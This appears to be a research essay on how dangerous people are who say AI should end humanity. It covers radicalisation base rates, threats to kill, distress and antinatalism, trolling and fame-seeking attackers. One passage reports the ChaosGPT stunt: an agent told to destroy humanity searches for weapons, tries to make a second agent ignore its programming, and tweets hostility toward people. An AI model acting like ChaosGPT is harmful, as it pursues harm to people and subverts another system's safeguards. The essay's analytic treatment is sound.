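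The 99 percent is a rough estimate, since nobody followed the 50,000 to see what they did. Some of the hundreds who acted did not hold the opinion, so the share of believers who act may be even lower than 1 percent. But polls tend to overstate support for violence, and if many of the 50,000 did not mean what they told pollsters, the sincere ones were more likely to act than the estimate implies. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, also give a figure of less than 1 percent, but they cite McCauley and Moskalenko for it, so it is not independent confirmation.

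Their own meta-analysis covered 127 studies, with about 350,000 participants in 20 mostly Western countries. They looked for factors associated with radical attitudes (approving of political violence), radical intentions (being willing to take part in it) and radical behaviour (having done so). Attitudes correlated at 0.48 with intentions but only at 0.30 with behaviour, so approval of violence accounted for 9 percent of the variation in behaviour.

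Political violence was more closely associated with several facts about people's lives than with their opinions. The correlation was 0.63 for having been in prison, 0.37 for recently losing a job and 0.35 for having a criminal record. For having friends involved in crime or extremism it was 0.30, about the same as for radical attitudes. If these results also hold for supporters of human extinction, one who has just lost a job and has a history of violence is more worrying than one with the same opinion and neither problem.

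These correlations do not show how often approval leads to violence. Many of the studies of behaviour compared known terrorists with the general public or with nonviolent radicals, so the researchers chose how many terrorists to include. Most of the studies also questioned people only once, so they can't show whether people held an opinion before the violence or adopted it afterwards as a justification.

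The newest large study, *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026), took the twelve strongest correlates of radical intentions from the meta-analysis and tested them against each other on 10,407 people in 40 countries. Three were consistently linked to radical intentions: finding moral justifications for violence, feeling an obsessive passion for a cause, and believing that one's group suffers discrimination. The first two were also linked to radical intentions among 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. But like the need for chaos surveys, the study measured what people said they were willing to do, and even the prisoners were asked about their current intentions, not their crimes.

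Some successionists may well have an obsessive passion for AI. The belief that humanity ought to end could also provide a moral justification for violence, but many people who hold it, including David Benatar, explicitly reject killing. Discrimination applies less clearly, because people who want all of humanity to disappear are usually not defending a mistreated group.

People who support violence cannot attack without the means and an opportunity. McCauley and Moskalenko describe Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian who spent months calling for jihad on the internet and did nothing more. Then Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan, and he blew himself up at a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan. During his first months online, he would have looked like one of the 99 percent who never act.

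McCauley and Moskalenko acknowledge that the two-pyramid model fits people who attack alone least well. Many terrorists join a group because of a friend or relative and adopt its ideas later, but a lone attacker may go straight from opinion to violence. This matters because supporters of extinction by AI have no known armed group to join, so anyone who attacked on behalf of the idea would probably do it alone. McCauley and Moskalenko think lone attackers are rare and may be of two types. The first are isolated people with a grievance and, often, depression, who resemble school shooters. The second are people with normal social lives who feel so strongly for the victims of some injustice that they think they have to act. Their example of the second type is Clayton Waagner, who shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats and whose turning point came while he was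 holding his stillborn granddaughter. The suffering of children or animals could conceivably affect a philosophical pessimist in the same way.

### Threats to kill

The highest rates come from people who threatened to kill someone. In *Threats to kill*, Warren, Mullen and colleagues (2007) traced 613 of the 668 people convicted of this offence in the criminal courts of Victoria, Australia, in 1993 and 1994, using police records from ten years later. By then, 44 percent had a new conviction for a violent offence, and 19 people (3 percent) had committed a homicide. Another eight had been convicted of attempted murder. Sixteen had killed themselves, and three had been killed by others.

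These figures probably understate the violence, since many assaults never lead to a conviction. The homicide rate was more than 100 times the rate expected by chance. Warren and colleagues showed that threats did predict violence in this group, contrary to what psychiatrists had often assured one another. The danger extended beyond the people who had been threatened, who made up only five of those the 19 killers went on to kill.

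An earlier and much smaller follow-up had a similar result. The psychiatrist John MacDonald followed 100 patients whom other doctors had referred to him because of threats to kill. Five years later, three had killed someone and four had killed themselves. More recently, *The duality of risk from threats* searched Australian coroners' records for 757 people who had come to the attention of police or health services after threatening to kill someone else. During the follow-up period, 11 percent died, more than half of them by suicide (about 6 percent of the whole group). People who threaten others may therefore be as great a danger to themselves as to others.

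The rate of violence is much higher here than among people with violent opinions, partly because almost everyone who was only joking or venting was excluded before the study began. In Victoria, a threat to kill counted as an offence only if it frightened the victim. The victim then had to go to the police, the police had to bring a charge, and a court had to convict. Warren and colleagues point out that people make death threats at sporting events that nobody takes seriously. Those people would not have been in the study.

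Many of those who were included also had other problems. About 60 percent were in court for something more serious than the threat. About 40 percent had been in contact with public mental health services, and 64 percent had a conviction or diagnosis related to drugs or alcohol. More than nine in ten were men, and their average age was 31. A group like this would commit a lot of violence even if none of them had ever threatened anybody. Warren and colleagues had no comparison group of similar people who had made no threats, so they could not say how much the threat itself added to the risk of violence.

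These problems do not explain the whole result. Warren and colleagues looked separately at 207 people whose main or only offence was the threat and who had not gone to prison for it. Of these, 33 percent were later convicted of violence, and five (2.4 percent) committed a homicide. Victim surveys suggest that about 30 percent of people who receive frightening threats report them, and most complaints in Victoria led to charges and then to convictions, so the people convicted were more than a tiny fraction of all those who make such threats. Even if nobody whose threats went unreported ever hurt anyone, the overall rate of later violence would still be several percent.

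The measured share of threats that lead to violence depends heavily on where researchers find their cases. *No Idle Threat* (2019) states that most threats are harmless expressions of emotion, yet 55 percent of the threats in its sample led to violence. The sample consisted of 236 psychiatric patients whose threats appeared in incident reports. Staff are presumably more likely to write a report when a threat ends in an assault than when the patient calms down.

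People who post opinions about extinction differ greatly from the people in these studies. Three-quarters of those in the Victoria study had threatened a partner, relative, acquaintance or co-worker, whom they could easily reach. Almost everyone in that study had made the threat out loud or by telephone, and only five were known to have made it by letter. They had also said they would do the killing themselves, which supporters of extinction rarely say.

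The closest match would be someone who threatens a well-known person in AI, but only one of the 613 had threatened a public figure. Research on threats to public figures has generally found that they do not help predict an attack, and one study of letters to Hollywood celebrities linked threats with a lower risk.

### Speakers who attack and attackers who spoke

After an attack, reporters often find that the attacker had been posting about violence for months. This doesn't show that people who post such things are likely to attack someone, because the share of them who do can be very low even when nearly all attackers posted about violence beforehand.

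Suppose 5,000 people in a population of a million adults say that humanity should end. Over the next ten years, ten people in the population carry out an attack, and eight of them had said this beforehand. These numbers are invented, and the 5,000 matches the half a percent in the earlier example about polls.

| | Attacks | Does not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said humanity should end | 8 | 4,992 | 5,000 |
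| Did not say it | 2 | 994,998 | 995,000 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Reading down the first column, 80 percent of the attackers had spoken. Reading across the first row, only 8 of the 5,000 speakers attacked, which is 0.16 percent, or 1 in 625. Bayes' theorem connects the two figures:

P(attack | spoke) = P(spoke | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(spoke) = 0.8 × 0.00001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.0016

The vertical bar means "given that". Attacks are so rare that the result stays small even when nearly every attacker has spoken.

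The statement is still evidence of higher risk. Someone who has not made it has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of attacking, so in this example a person who has made it is roughly 800 times as likely to attack. A statement can multiply the risk by hundreds and still leave it well below 1 percent. Two of the ten attackers had not made the statement, so silence does not prove that someone is safe.

The formula also helps to explain why threats and opinions are followed by violence at such different rates. If 50,000 people talked about the end of humanity instead of 5,000, and the same eight attackers were among them, the chance that a speaker attacks would fall to 1 in 6,250. The more common a remark is among harmless people, the weaker it is as evidence that a speaker is dangerous. Jokes about robot overlords are very common, whereas few people are convicted of frightening a former partner with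 a death threat, and those few are much more likely to be violent.

Nobody knows the real figures for people who support extinction by AI. Even for terrorism in general, researchers disagree about how many attackers held radical beliefs beforehand. Wolfowicz and colleagues think such beliefs probably lie behind almost all attacks, whereas McCauley and Moskalenko say many people take part for love, status, revenge or escape, without holding such beliefs. Both groups agree that very few people who hold radical beliefs ever attack anyone.

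### Which group do supporters of extinction resemble?

Successionists are best compared with people who hold radical opinions, though the comparison is not close. Both groups approve of something terrible that they have not done. But people who justify suicide bombing could in principle copy the killings they approve of, which people like them have carried out, whereas only a future AI could bring about the extinction that successionists approve of. Successionists also have no armed movement to recruit them and, usually, no enemy to take revenge on. These differences suggest that they are less likely to turn to violence than the people in the polls.

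One difference, however, suggests a higher risk of violence. Someone who thinks all humans deserve to die could attack anybody, while a jihadist or an anti-abortion extremist has particular targets, which may be far away or well guarded. This applies mainly to people who hate humanity, and much less to those who admire AI or want to reduce suffering.

A rough way to check whether 1 percent is too high is to work out how many attackers it implies. If half a percent of American adults sincerely wanted humanity to end and 1 percent of them acted on it, there would be over 10,000 attackers. Nothing on that scale has happened, so either far fewer people hold the view or far fewer than 1 percent of them act on it, and quite possibly both. Even if only 10,000 Americans held it, 1 percent would be 100 attackers. That many would be hard to overlook, although some of them might not have acted yet.

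A supporter who starts to talk about a particular person, place or date, and about what they themselves will do, no longer fits this comparison. They have begun to resemble the people in Victoria, even if they still give AI and the future of intelligence as their reasons.

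## What part does psychological distress play?

Some people who say that humanity should end are in despair, and may be describing their own lives more than anyone else's. Nobody seems to have measured distress in people who support extinction by AI, but researchers have measured it in antinatalists, embittered patients and mass killers. Their results give some idea of how often distress leads people to say that humanity should end, and how dangerous it is.

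### From one's own pain to everyone's

Depressed people may feel that their own lives are not worth living and conclude that nobody's life is. *Dying online* explains that the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and his colleagues traced suicidality to hopelessness. Someone who cannot imagine their own life improving may find it hard to imagine that anyone's will. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning overgeneralisation. It could plausibly explain why depression and pessimistic philosophy might go together, but this is a conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to follow depressed people and see whether they gave up the view as they recovered.

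Humiliation could have a similar effect through embitterment, a lasting reaction to injustice, humiliation or breach of trust. *Embitterment* (Balder and Linden, 2021) describes it as a mixture of aggression towards the world, fantasies of revenge, cynicism, withdrawal and sometimes suicidal thoughts. An embittered person might well welcome a machine that punished everybody. That paper is theoretical, but *Embitterment and Aggression in Psychotherapy Patients* (Linden, 2022) found marked embitterment in 22 percent of 118 outpatients, and the more embittered patients tended to be more aggressive.

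However, embittered people usually direct their anger at whoever hurt them. Noack-Lühnsdorf (2024) studied 127 patients at a rehabilitation clinic who reported strong embitterment or fantasies of aggression or suicide. Most had aggressive fantasies, and in 94.1 percent of cases the target was the person who had wronged them. Many embittered people do not want revenge at all. In *Embitterment symptoms and comorbid psychopathology in an anxiety outpatient clinic*, 62 percent of 315 patients reported severe emotional pain when they recalled what had happened, but only 27 percent reported severe thoughts of revenge. The step from hating a bully to hating humanity is therefore probably unusual, and it is the least supported part of the explanation.

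Other people want their own pain to stop and may express this as a wish for everything to stop. *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality* examined messages to a text helpline. Young people often wrote that they wanted to die, but when counsellors asked further, many meant something else. One had no plan and was just "sick of being me and hurting". Another had nobody to talk to. Presumably people can also say "I want us all to die" when they mean that they want to stop hurting. Nobody has tested this, and these clients were talking only about their own deaths.

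### Extended suicide

Psychiatrists speak of "extended suicide" when a suicidal person also kills others, typically their own children, as part of the same act. *Neonaticide, infanticide, and filicide* describes a study of 30 parents who killed 51 children and then themselves. The researchers found evidence of depressive symptoms in 57 percent of the cases and of psychosis in 27 percent. They classed most of the killings as altruistic, a category for parents who believe death will spare the child suffering.

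These parents were not necessarily angry with their victims, so a person can be dangerous without sounding hostile. *Paternal Filicide in Sweden* found that fathers who killed a child and themselves had always planned it and never did it during a conflict with the child.

Their reasoning resembles an extreme form of pessimism, in which life is suffering and death is a mercy. There is no evidence that wishing for AI to end humanity leads to extended suicide, though the two may seem similar. The parents killed people they lived with and felt responsible for, whereas someone who hopes that machines will kill everyone has no such tie to most of the victims. Ideas of extended suicide also seem to be rare. Only 3.2 percent of Noack-Lühnsdorf's patients, or about four people, reported them, even though the clinic had selected its patients for being embittered or having violent or suicidal thoughts.

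### Depression and antinatalist views

Studies of antinatalism provide the most direct evidence that low mood accompanies a bleak view of human existence. Antinatalism is an imperfect substitute for support for extinction by AI, since antinatalists may not want anyone to die and successionists may not object to people having children.

Schönegger (2021), in *What's up with anti-natalists?*, surveyed 194 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated their agreement with four antinatalist statements. Two were a longer and a shorter version of Benatar's argument about pain and pleasure, and a third was that having children is wrong because humans do so much harm. The mildest was only that people who expect their child to have a miserable life should not have one. Participants also completed a depression questionnaire and a test of the "dark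 triad" of personality traits: Machiavellianism (cynicism and a readiness to manipulate people), psychopathy (callousness and lack of restraint) and narcissism.

Depression correlated at 0.54 with antinatalist views, so it accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in them. The correlations were 0.62 for psychopathy, 0.49 for Machiavellianism and 0.29 for narcissism. These are strong relationships by the standards of personality research, but few participants can have been committed antinatalists, because on average they agreed only with the mildest statement. Their average depression score was 40.5, and clinicians usually associate depression with scores above 50.

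Schönegger then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether the data fit a chain in which one thing affects a second, which in turn affects a third. The data fitted a chain from psychopathy or Machiavellianism to depression to antinatalist views, but not one that started with narcissism. But Schönegger measured everything in the same survey, so the analysis can't establish what came first. Someone might also become depressed after becoming convinced that every birth is a harm.

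Careless answers may have inflated the correlations, as they can in surveys about violence. Half the depression items were reverse-scored, so a person who chose the top answer to every question would have scored 50 for depression, well above average, and the maximum for antinatalism. Schönegger removed 82 people who could not summarise one of the antinatalist arguments, which should have excluded many careless respondents. When the analysis included everyone, the correlation for narcissism rose from 0.29 to 0.47, which suggests that the people removed would have distorted the results.

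About two months later, 99 of the same participants answered again. The correlations were 0.50 for psychopathy and 0.47 for Machiavellianism, but the one for narcissism had disappeared. Schönegger gives no figure for depression in this follow-up, so it supports the findings on personality much better than the finding on mood. Because it surveyed the same people, it also can't show that the results hold for others. By then Covid-19 had shut down most of the United States, yet agreement with antinatalism had not risen, and agreement with the misanthropic statement had fallen from 2.93 to 2.44 out of 5. However, the participants who suffered most may not have taken the second survey.

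A later study found a weaker link with unhappiness. *Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* tested a more carefully designed questionnaire on 297 people and found a correlation of −0.20 between antinatalism and life satisfaction, which explains 4 percent of the variation. Social conservatism had a correlation of −0.43, so participants' politics predicted their views on procreation better than their life satisfaction did. The difference from Schönegger's result may be partly because low life satisfaction is not the same as depression. The researchers also recruited 99 self-described antinatalists from Reddit but did not measure their mood.

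Meehan, Zeigler-Hill and Shackelford (2022), in *Dark personality traits and anti-natalist beliefs*, tried to extend Schönegger's work with 448 American adults. They divided each dark trait into narrower ones and found that the hostile ones were linked to antinatalism. Psychopathic meanness, for example, had correlations of 0.26 to 0.41 with the three stronger antinatalist statements and almost none with the mildest. People who saw the world as dangerous or dull also agreed more with antinatalism, and these beliefs accounted for a small part of some of the links between personality and antinatalism.

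Meehan and colleagues did not measure depression, so their study neither confirms nor refutes Schönegger's finding about it. The closest trait they measured was neurotic narcissism, which is marked by negative emotion and a need for reassurance. Its correlations with the three stronger statements were between −0.12 and −0.01. They also point out that great concern for others could lead people to antinatalism, because someone who cannot bear suffering may not want to create anyone who will suffer. None of the studies has found evidence that this happens, but they mostly surveyed ordinary people reacting to an argument, and committed antinatalists may have different reasons.

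A British preprint, *Exploring Psychopathology in Antinatalist and Childfree Individuals*, compared three groups among 492 people without children. Of these, 258 wanted children or were undecided, 199 did not want them for personal, social or economic reasons, and 35 did not want them for moral reasons. The researchers counted only the 35 as antinatalists and found no evidence that they were more distressed than the other two groups on measures that included depression, anxiety and suicidal behaviour.

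With only 35 antinatalists, the study could have missed a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation, by a rough calculation. If Schönegger's correlation of 0.54 applied to these people, and the 35 were the 7 percent with the strongest antinatalist views, they should have been about one standard deviation more depressed than average, which the researchers would probably have noticed. A correlation of 0.20 would produce a gap of less than 0.4 standard deviations, which they could easily have missed. Together, the studies fit a weak link between distress and antinatalism better than a strong one.

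*The Causes and Role of Antinatalism in Poland* (Karuga, Szmyd and colleagues, 2022) is sometimes relevant to this debate, but it uses "antinatalist" differently, to mean anyone who had no children and wanted none, whatever the reason. Among its 1,240 respondents, these people were no more depressed overall than the other respondents, although the women among them were more depressed and anxious than other women.

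Even a strong link between depression and antinatalism would not show that antinatalism is false. Depressed people may underestimate how good life is, but some psychologists think mildly depressed people see certain things more accurately because they lack the usual optimism. Schönegger leans towards the first interpretation but says the data cannot decide between them. Either way, Benatar's argument has to be judged on its premises, and diagnosing the person who makes it does not answer it.

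Distress also seems a poor explanation for successionism, because the reasons successionists give are hopeful. Faggella, for instance, looks forward to minds happier than ours. Some successionists may still be unhappy, and no study has tested whether they are more depressed than other people who work on AI.

### How dangerous is despair?

Most distressed people never hurt anyone. *A Moving Target*, a review of firearm deaths and mental health, notes that people with mental illness are more likely to be victims of violence than to commit it, and that most gun deaths in the United States are suicides. Distressed people are usually a greater danger to themselves than to others. Suicide was a serious risk even among the Australians who had threatened to kill someone else.

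Yet many mass killers were suicidal. CNA (2024), an American research organisation, reports that 70 percent of 197 people who committed mass shootings over about 60 years had a history of suicidality or intended to die in the attack. According to the National Institute of Justice, which describes the same database, 30 percent were suicidal beforehand and another 39 percent during the shooting. Someone who expects to die has little reason to fear prison, and may no longer care what happens to anyone else.

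As with violent talk, suicidality is common among killers, but very few suicidal people kill. Seventy percent of the 197 shooters is 138 people, or a little over two a year. Even if only a million Americans were suicidal in any given year, and the true number is far higher, about 1 in 430,000 of them would commit a mass shooting that year. Suicidality is much too common to identify a future killer on its own.

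The pattern may also be weaker among people who kill for a cause. CNA cites a study of far-right and jihadist attacks in the United States, in which suicide attackers were no more likely than other attackers to have attempted suicide before. An attacker inspired by the idea of human extinction could resemble either group. The Palm Springs bomber, a self-described promortalist, died in his own attack.

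### Threats as cries for help

Many mass shooters tell someone beforehand that they intend to hurt people, which threat assessors call leakage. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) asked whether leakage is a bid for fame or a cry for help, suicide researchers' term for the way suicidal people signal distress. They studied 170 people who killed at least four others in public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Coders searched diaries, court records, news reports and other public sources for signs of distress and statements of intent.

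Of the 170 shooters, 79 had told somebody they intended to do harm. More than half of these had spoken only of violence in general, not of a shooting. Most had spoken in person, and only ten online. The table shows how the proportion varied.

| Group of shooters | Told someone of an intention to do harm |
|---|---|
| All | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| Not known to be suicidal | 15 of 47 (32%) |
| Suicidal before the shooting | 35 of 53 (66%) |
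| Intended to die in the shooting | 29 of 68 (43%) |
| Had received counselling | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Psychosis played a part in the crime | 17 of 51 (33%) |
| Aged 20 or under | 18 of 21 (86%) |

Peterson and colleagues then adjusted for age, location and several other factors. The odds that a shooter had told someone were 7.0 times as high for those who had received counselling and 3.7 times as high for those who had been suicidal before the attack. Both figures are very uncertain because there were so few cases. The plausible range is 2.0 to 24.8 for counselling and 1.0 to 13.6 for being suicidal. Depressed mood made no clear difference after adjustment.

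Peterson and colleagues tested fame-seeking in a separate model, using factors such as careful planning, an interest in earlier massacres and a theatrical element to the crime. None of these factors is statistically significant in the corrected figures in *Errors in Table* (2022). The original table appeared to show a strong effect for a fame-seeking motive because of a misprint. Peterson and colleagues concluded that leakage may be best understood as a cry for help. Many of the shooters had been suicidal, had been in contact with someone who might have helped, and had told another person before they acted.

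This interpretation is reasonable, but it isn't the only one. Reporters investigate some shooters much more thoroughly than others, and the coders recorded "no" when they found no information about a shooter's mental health. A well-documented shooter was therefore more likely to have both a known history of counselling and a known statement of intent, even if the two were unrelated. The lack of a significant result for fame-seeking doesn't rule it out either, since only 12 shooters clearly had that motive, and eight of them had told someone.

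The study also included only people who went on to kill, with no comparison group of people who said similar things and hurt nobody, so it can't show how often a cry for help precedes violence. A cry for help can also be a genuine warning. These 79 people were all asking for help, on this interpretation, and each killed at least four people.

### What a listener can do

Someone who hears a friend say that humanity deserves to die can ask what has happened and whether the friend is thinking about suicide. It is best to ask directly, as the helpline counsellors did. There is no good evidence for the common worry that asking will put the idea into someone's head. If the answer is yes, the listener can stay in touch, help the friend reach a doctor or a crisis line, and call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate.

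The listener should also ask about thoughts of hurting other people, because many who have them will not bring them up. In Noack-Lühnsdorf's study, only a third of patients mentioned their aggressive fantasies without being asked. In 17.9 percent of cases, the therapist thought there was a realistic chance that the patient would act on the fantasies. Nobody checked these clinical judgements against later events, but the figure is high enough to justify the question.

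An offer of help may fail the first time. Balder and Linden warn that embittered people often reject help because they want the world to see what it did to them. Peterson and colleagues fear that criminal charges may deepen the crisis of someone who is suicidal and hopeless. But if the person has named a victim or begun to prepare an attack, the listener needs to tell somebody who can intervene, even if the person is very unhappy and seems to need sympathy.

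## What part do attention-seeking and joking play?

Some people say that AI should end humanity because they want a laugh, an argument or an audience, not because they are in despair or mean it. Friends and moderators often assume this when they hear something monstrous, and they are probably right most of the time. But people have killed for attention, so this assumption needs checking.

### The rewards of saying something shocking

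Someone who posts that humanity deserves to be replaced by AI may get hundreds of replies and enjoy them without believing what they wrote. A post saying that AI will have mixed effects is unlikely to start an argument. People who care a lot about status seem especially drawn to this kind of provocation. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries. In every country, those more willing to take risks for status were more hostile in online political discussions. The desire for status may also contribute to need for chaos.

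A shocking statement can also win approval within a group. Faggella's audience applauded him. On Twitter, he has called "dumb apes forever" a "dumbass ending for earth life". Outsiders may find the tweet insulting, but it could amuse people who already agree and mark him as one of them.

Philosophers and AI researchers may also admire someone who follows an argument wherever it leads. Few conclusions are as unpleasant as the view that human extinction would be welcome, so accepting it is a good way to show that willingness. Sincere people gain this admiration too, so gaining it doesn't show that a speaker is pretending.

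*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why the idea spreads, suggests a more private reward than attention. Successionism may relieve the strain on people who build AI and fear that it will end badly, by letting them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. This is plausible, but the essay offers no measurements to support it. One commenter objected that a similar essay could explain away worries about AI safety, and that it is bad form to speculate about opponents' psychology before answering their arguments.

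### Why people say more online

People often say things on the internet that they would not say to someone's face. The psychologist John Suler called this the online disinhibition effect. Suler (2004), in *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, attributes it to six factors:

- **Anonymity.** People can keep what they post separate from the rest of their lives, and may even persuade themselves that it "isn't me at all".
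- **Invisibility.** They can't see anyone frown or look hurt.
- **Delay.** They can post something hostile and leave before anyone answers.
- **Voices in the head.** They read other people's messages in a voice they have imagined, so the exchange can feel like talking to themselves.
- **Make-believe.** They may treat online life as a game with its own rules.
- **Weaker authority.** They see few signs of anyone's rank, so they worry less about disapproval.

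Suler argues that someone who is gentle in person and vicious online has two sides, neither of which is the "true self". On this view, an anonymous post calling for extermination reflects one side of its author, but it doesn't reveal what the author really wants.

Later surveys suggest that the internet changes people less than Suler's theoretical paper implies. In Bor and colleagues' survey, people who were hostile online were usually also hostile offline, with a standardised coefficient of 0.77, where 1 would be close to a perfect match. That alone does not rule out disinhibition, because everyone could become somewhat nastier online and keep the same ranking. But Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, looked for such a change in eight studies with 8,434 participants and found little sign of one. Hostile people were about as hostile in both settings,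 but more people could see their hostility online.

Those studies were about political arguments. Anonymity may matter more for trolling, since people in one experiment wrote more trolling comments in an anonymous chat room than in one where others could identify them. Neither finding applies well to the best-known successionists, who speak under their own names, often to live audiences.

### What trolls want

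A troll starts or worsens arguments online for amusement, often by deception. Volkmer, Gaube and colleagues (2023), in *Troll story*, explain that a troll's message may seem sincere but be designed to provoke people and waste their time. A skilled troll's call for human extinction may therefore read exactly like a sincere one.

Cook, Schaafsma and Antheunis (2018) interviewed 22 self-confessed trolls about online gaming for *Under the bridge* and found that their main motives were enjoyment, revenge and thrill-seeking. Other studies add boredom and a wish for attention. Volkmer and colleagues tested whether rejection makes people want to troll. They had 1,026 German speakers play a computer game in which the other players either included or excluded them, then asked how much they felt like trolling. Exclusion generally made no difference, and it slightly reduced the urge among those who felt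 most excluded. But being briefly excluded in a game is much milder than years of loneliness.

Personality is a better guide to who trolls online. *Relationship Between Online Trolling and Dark Tetrad Personality Traits* (Hidalgo-Fuentes, González-Pérez and Martínez-Álvarez, 2025) combined 24 articles covering 14,044 people. Trolling correlated at 0.49 with sadism (taking pleasure in other people's suffering), 0.43 with psychopathy, 0.31 with Machiavellianism and 0.20 with narcissism, so narcissism seems to matter less than sadism.

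"He's only trolling" is therefore not entirely reassuring. But sadism explains only about a quarter of the variation in trolling, and some of the link may come from overlap between the questionnaires, since a person who enjoys upsetting strangers will score high on both sadism and trolling. One item in Volkmer and colleagues' trolling questionnaire was about thinking one's own posts are funny when other people find them offensive, which could also be true of someone who is just bad at telling jokes. A taste for dark humour is an even weaker sign. In *Do Dark Humour Users Have Dark Tendencies?*, it correlated at 0.36 with enjoying the idea of trolling someone back.

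Some people go online to troll. Nitschinsk, Tobin and Vanman (2023), in *A functionalist approach to online trolling*, asked 515 Australian students whether they liked anonymity because it let them behave badly without consequences. Those who agreed were more likely to have written comments like the trolling examples the researchers showed them, with a correlation of 0.51. Such people may already want to troll, and anonymity may give them the opportunity.

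### ChaosGPT and the survey of villains

In April 2023, someone told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity and posted a video of what happened. ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model break a goal into smaller tasks and use the internet to carry them out. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user gave it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and five goals: to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. The user also switched on "continuous mode", which let the program run without stopping.

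Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes what ChaosGPT did. It searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then started a second AI agent to do more research, which replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to get the agent to ignore its programming, failed, and went back to Google. It also posted on Twitter that humans were among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence. When Vice reported on the experiment, its only effect on the world had been two tweets to 19 followers.

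It looks like a stunt. Someone who seriously wanted to kill everyone would have reason to hide the attempt, but this user opened YouTube and Twitter accounts in the program's name. The character was a film villain, and searching for weapons is an odd way to seek immortality. The plot had little success, but the video had more than 119,000 views by the time Know Your Meme recorded it as an internet meme. The user's motives remain unknown, though, and viewers disagreed about whether the video was funny.

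A joke of this kind is harmless only if the tool can't do what the joker asks. Someone who gave the same instruction to a much more capable agent could cause damage without wanting to, so the instruction matters to the people who run such systems, whatever the motive.

Context can settle the meaning of words that sound alarming on their own. In April 2024, Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI risk, jokingly announced that it had surveyed 2,779 "malicious actors" on how they would use AI to cause a catastrophe. According to the announcement, most agreed to a follow-up survey if they succeeded, but none would register their plans in advance. It listed the participants as including terrorists, war criminals and anyone who had ever appeared on the reality shows *Love Island* or *The Apprentice*.

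The piece was an April Fools' joke, but one reader who opened it a few days after 1 April admitted taking it seriously until the reality shows came up. The date, the publisher and the absurd details all pointed to satire, and this reader missed the date and needed the details. A screenshot of the opening sentences would have removed most of these clues. Extinction jokes lose their context in much the same way when people share them, and a stranger who sees only the copied sentence can't tell what the original audience understood.

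### Are the loudest people the most dangerous?

Ryan Scrivens, a criminologist at Michigan State University, points out in GNET's *Examining Online Behaviours* (2024) that much thinking about extremism assumes, without testing it, that people who post the most extreme material are also the most violent. If that were true, counting posts would help to find violent people. Scrivens's own studies used the Canadian section of Stormfront, the largest white supremacist web forum.

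A former leading member of violent racist groups went through about 7,000 usernames and picked out people whose lives they knew about. The informant identified 49 users as violent, meaning they had committed several known acts of physical violence against people. Another 50 were not known to have been violent but had taken part in marches, leafleting or meetings. The non-violent users posted more, averaging about 353 posts each, compared with 257 for the violent users.

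They also posted more extreme material. GNET's *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (2022) compares 3,000 posts sampled from the two groups and from other forum users. Coders looked for extremist ideology and for "mobilisation", meaning language that suggested preparing for violence or encouraging others to take part. A later study compared the busiest 1 percent of days with ordinary days, using 500 posts from each group for each kind of day. The table shows how many times the coders found each kind of content. A single post could count more than once.

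| Content | Non-violent | Violent | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology, first study | 1,328 | 748 | 857 |
| Mobilisation, first study | 277 | 157 | 189 |
| Ideology, busiest days | 403 | 297 | 283 |
| Ideology, ordinary days | 726 | 371 | 468 |
| Mobilisation, busiest days | 92 | 147 | 46 |
| Mobilisation, ordinary days | 140 | 79 | 105 |

The non-violent group leads in every row except mobilisation on the busiest days. Scrivens suggests that violent users may have seen those days as a chance to reach more people. In the second study, those days bring the two groups almost level on mobilisation (232 and 226), but only because they supplied half the sample while producing about 4 percent of the forum's posts.

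Violent users may have posted less because they feared that the police or anti-racist groups were watching. Non-violent users may have seen their role as supplying the movement with ideas. If so, their posts could still have influenced people who were violent.

These studies are good evidence against judging danger by how much someone posts, but they don't show that people who post a lot are safe. The findings depend on one informant's knowledge of 99 people, and some of those classed as non-violent may have hidden their violence. Scrivens also did not know when the violence took place, so some of the posts may have come after it. Everyone in both groups was already an active extremist. In the wider population the relationship may be reversed, since Bor and colleagues cite a Danish study in which people who wrote more hostile tweets had more criminal convictions.

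Among supporters of extinction, the closest parallel to the non-violent group would be people who write long defences of the idea year after year. They might write so much only because writing is how they support the cause.

### Killing for attention

Some attackers used violence to get attention. *Fame-Seeking Rampage Shooters* (Lankford, 2016) compared shooters who had explicitly sought fame with other offenders. Lankford found 24 such shooters, according to the University of Alabama, where he works. They averaged 20.4 years old, compared with 34.5 for mass shooters in general, and tended to kill more people. One wrote in 2014 that he was tired of being invisible and that infamy was "better than total obscurity".

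In *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else*, Lankford and Madfis add that fame-seeking attackers often try to kill more people than earlier ones did, and can inspire imitators. The Good Men Project's *Mass Shooters Seeking Fame Aim for Surprise* describes a study of 189 mass shootings between 1966 and 2021. Fame-seekers in the study chose unusual places and targets, and surprise brought them more fame even after the researchers controlled for the number of deaths. Silva and Greene-Colozzi (2019) found that fame-seekers were overwhelmingly male and often saw themselves as victims.

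Very few people who want attention are like the 24 shooters, but those cases show that a person can both want attention and be dangerous. Fame-seeking shooters have also claimed an ideological cause more often than other mass shooters. A person could therefore care little about human extinction, use it to sound important, and still hurt someone.

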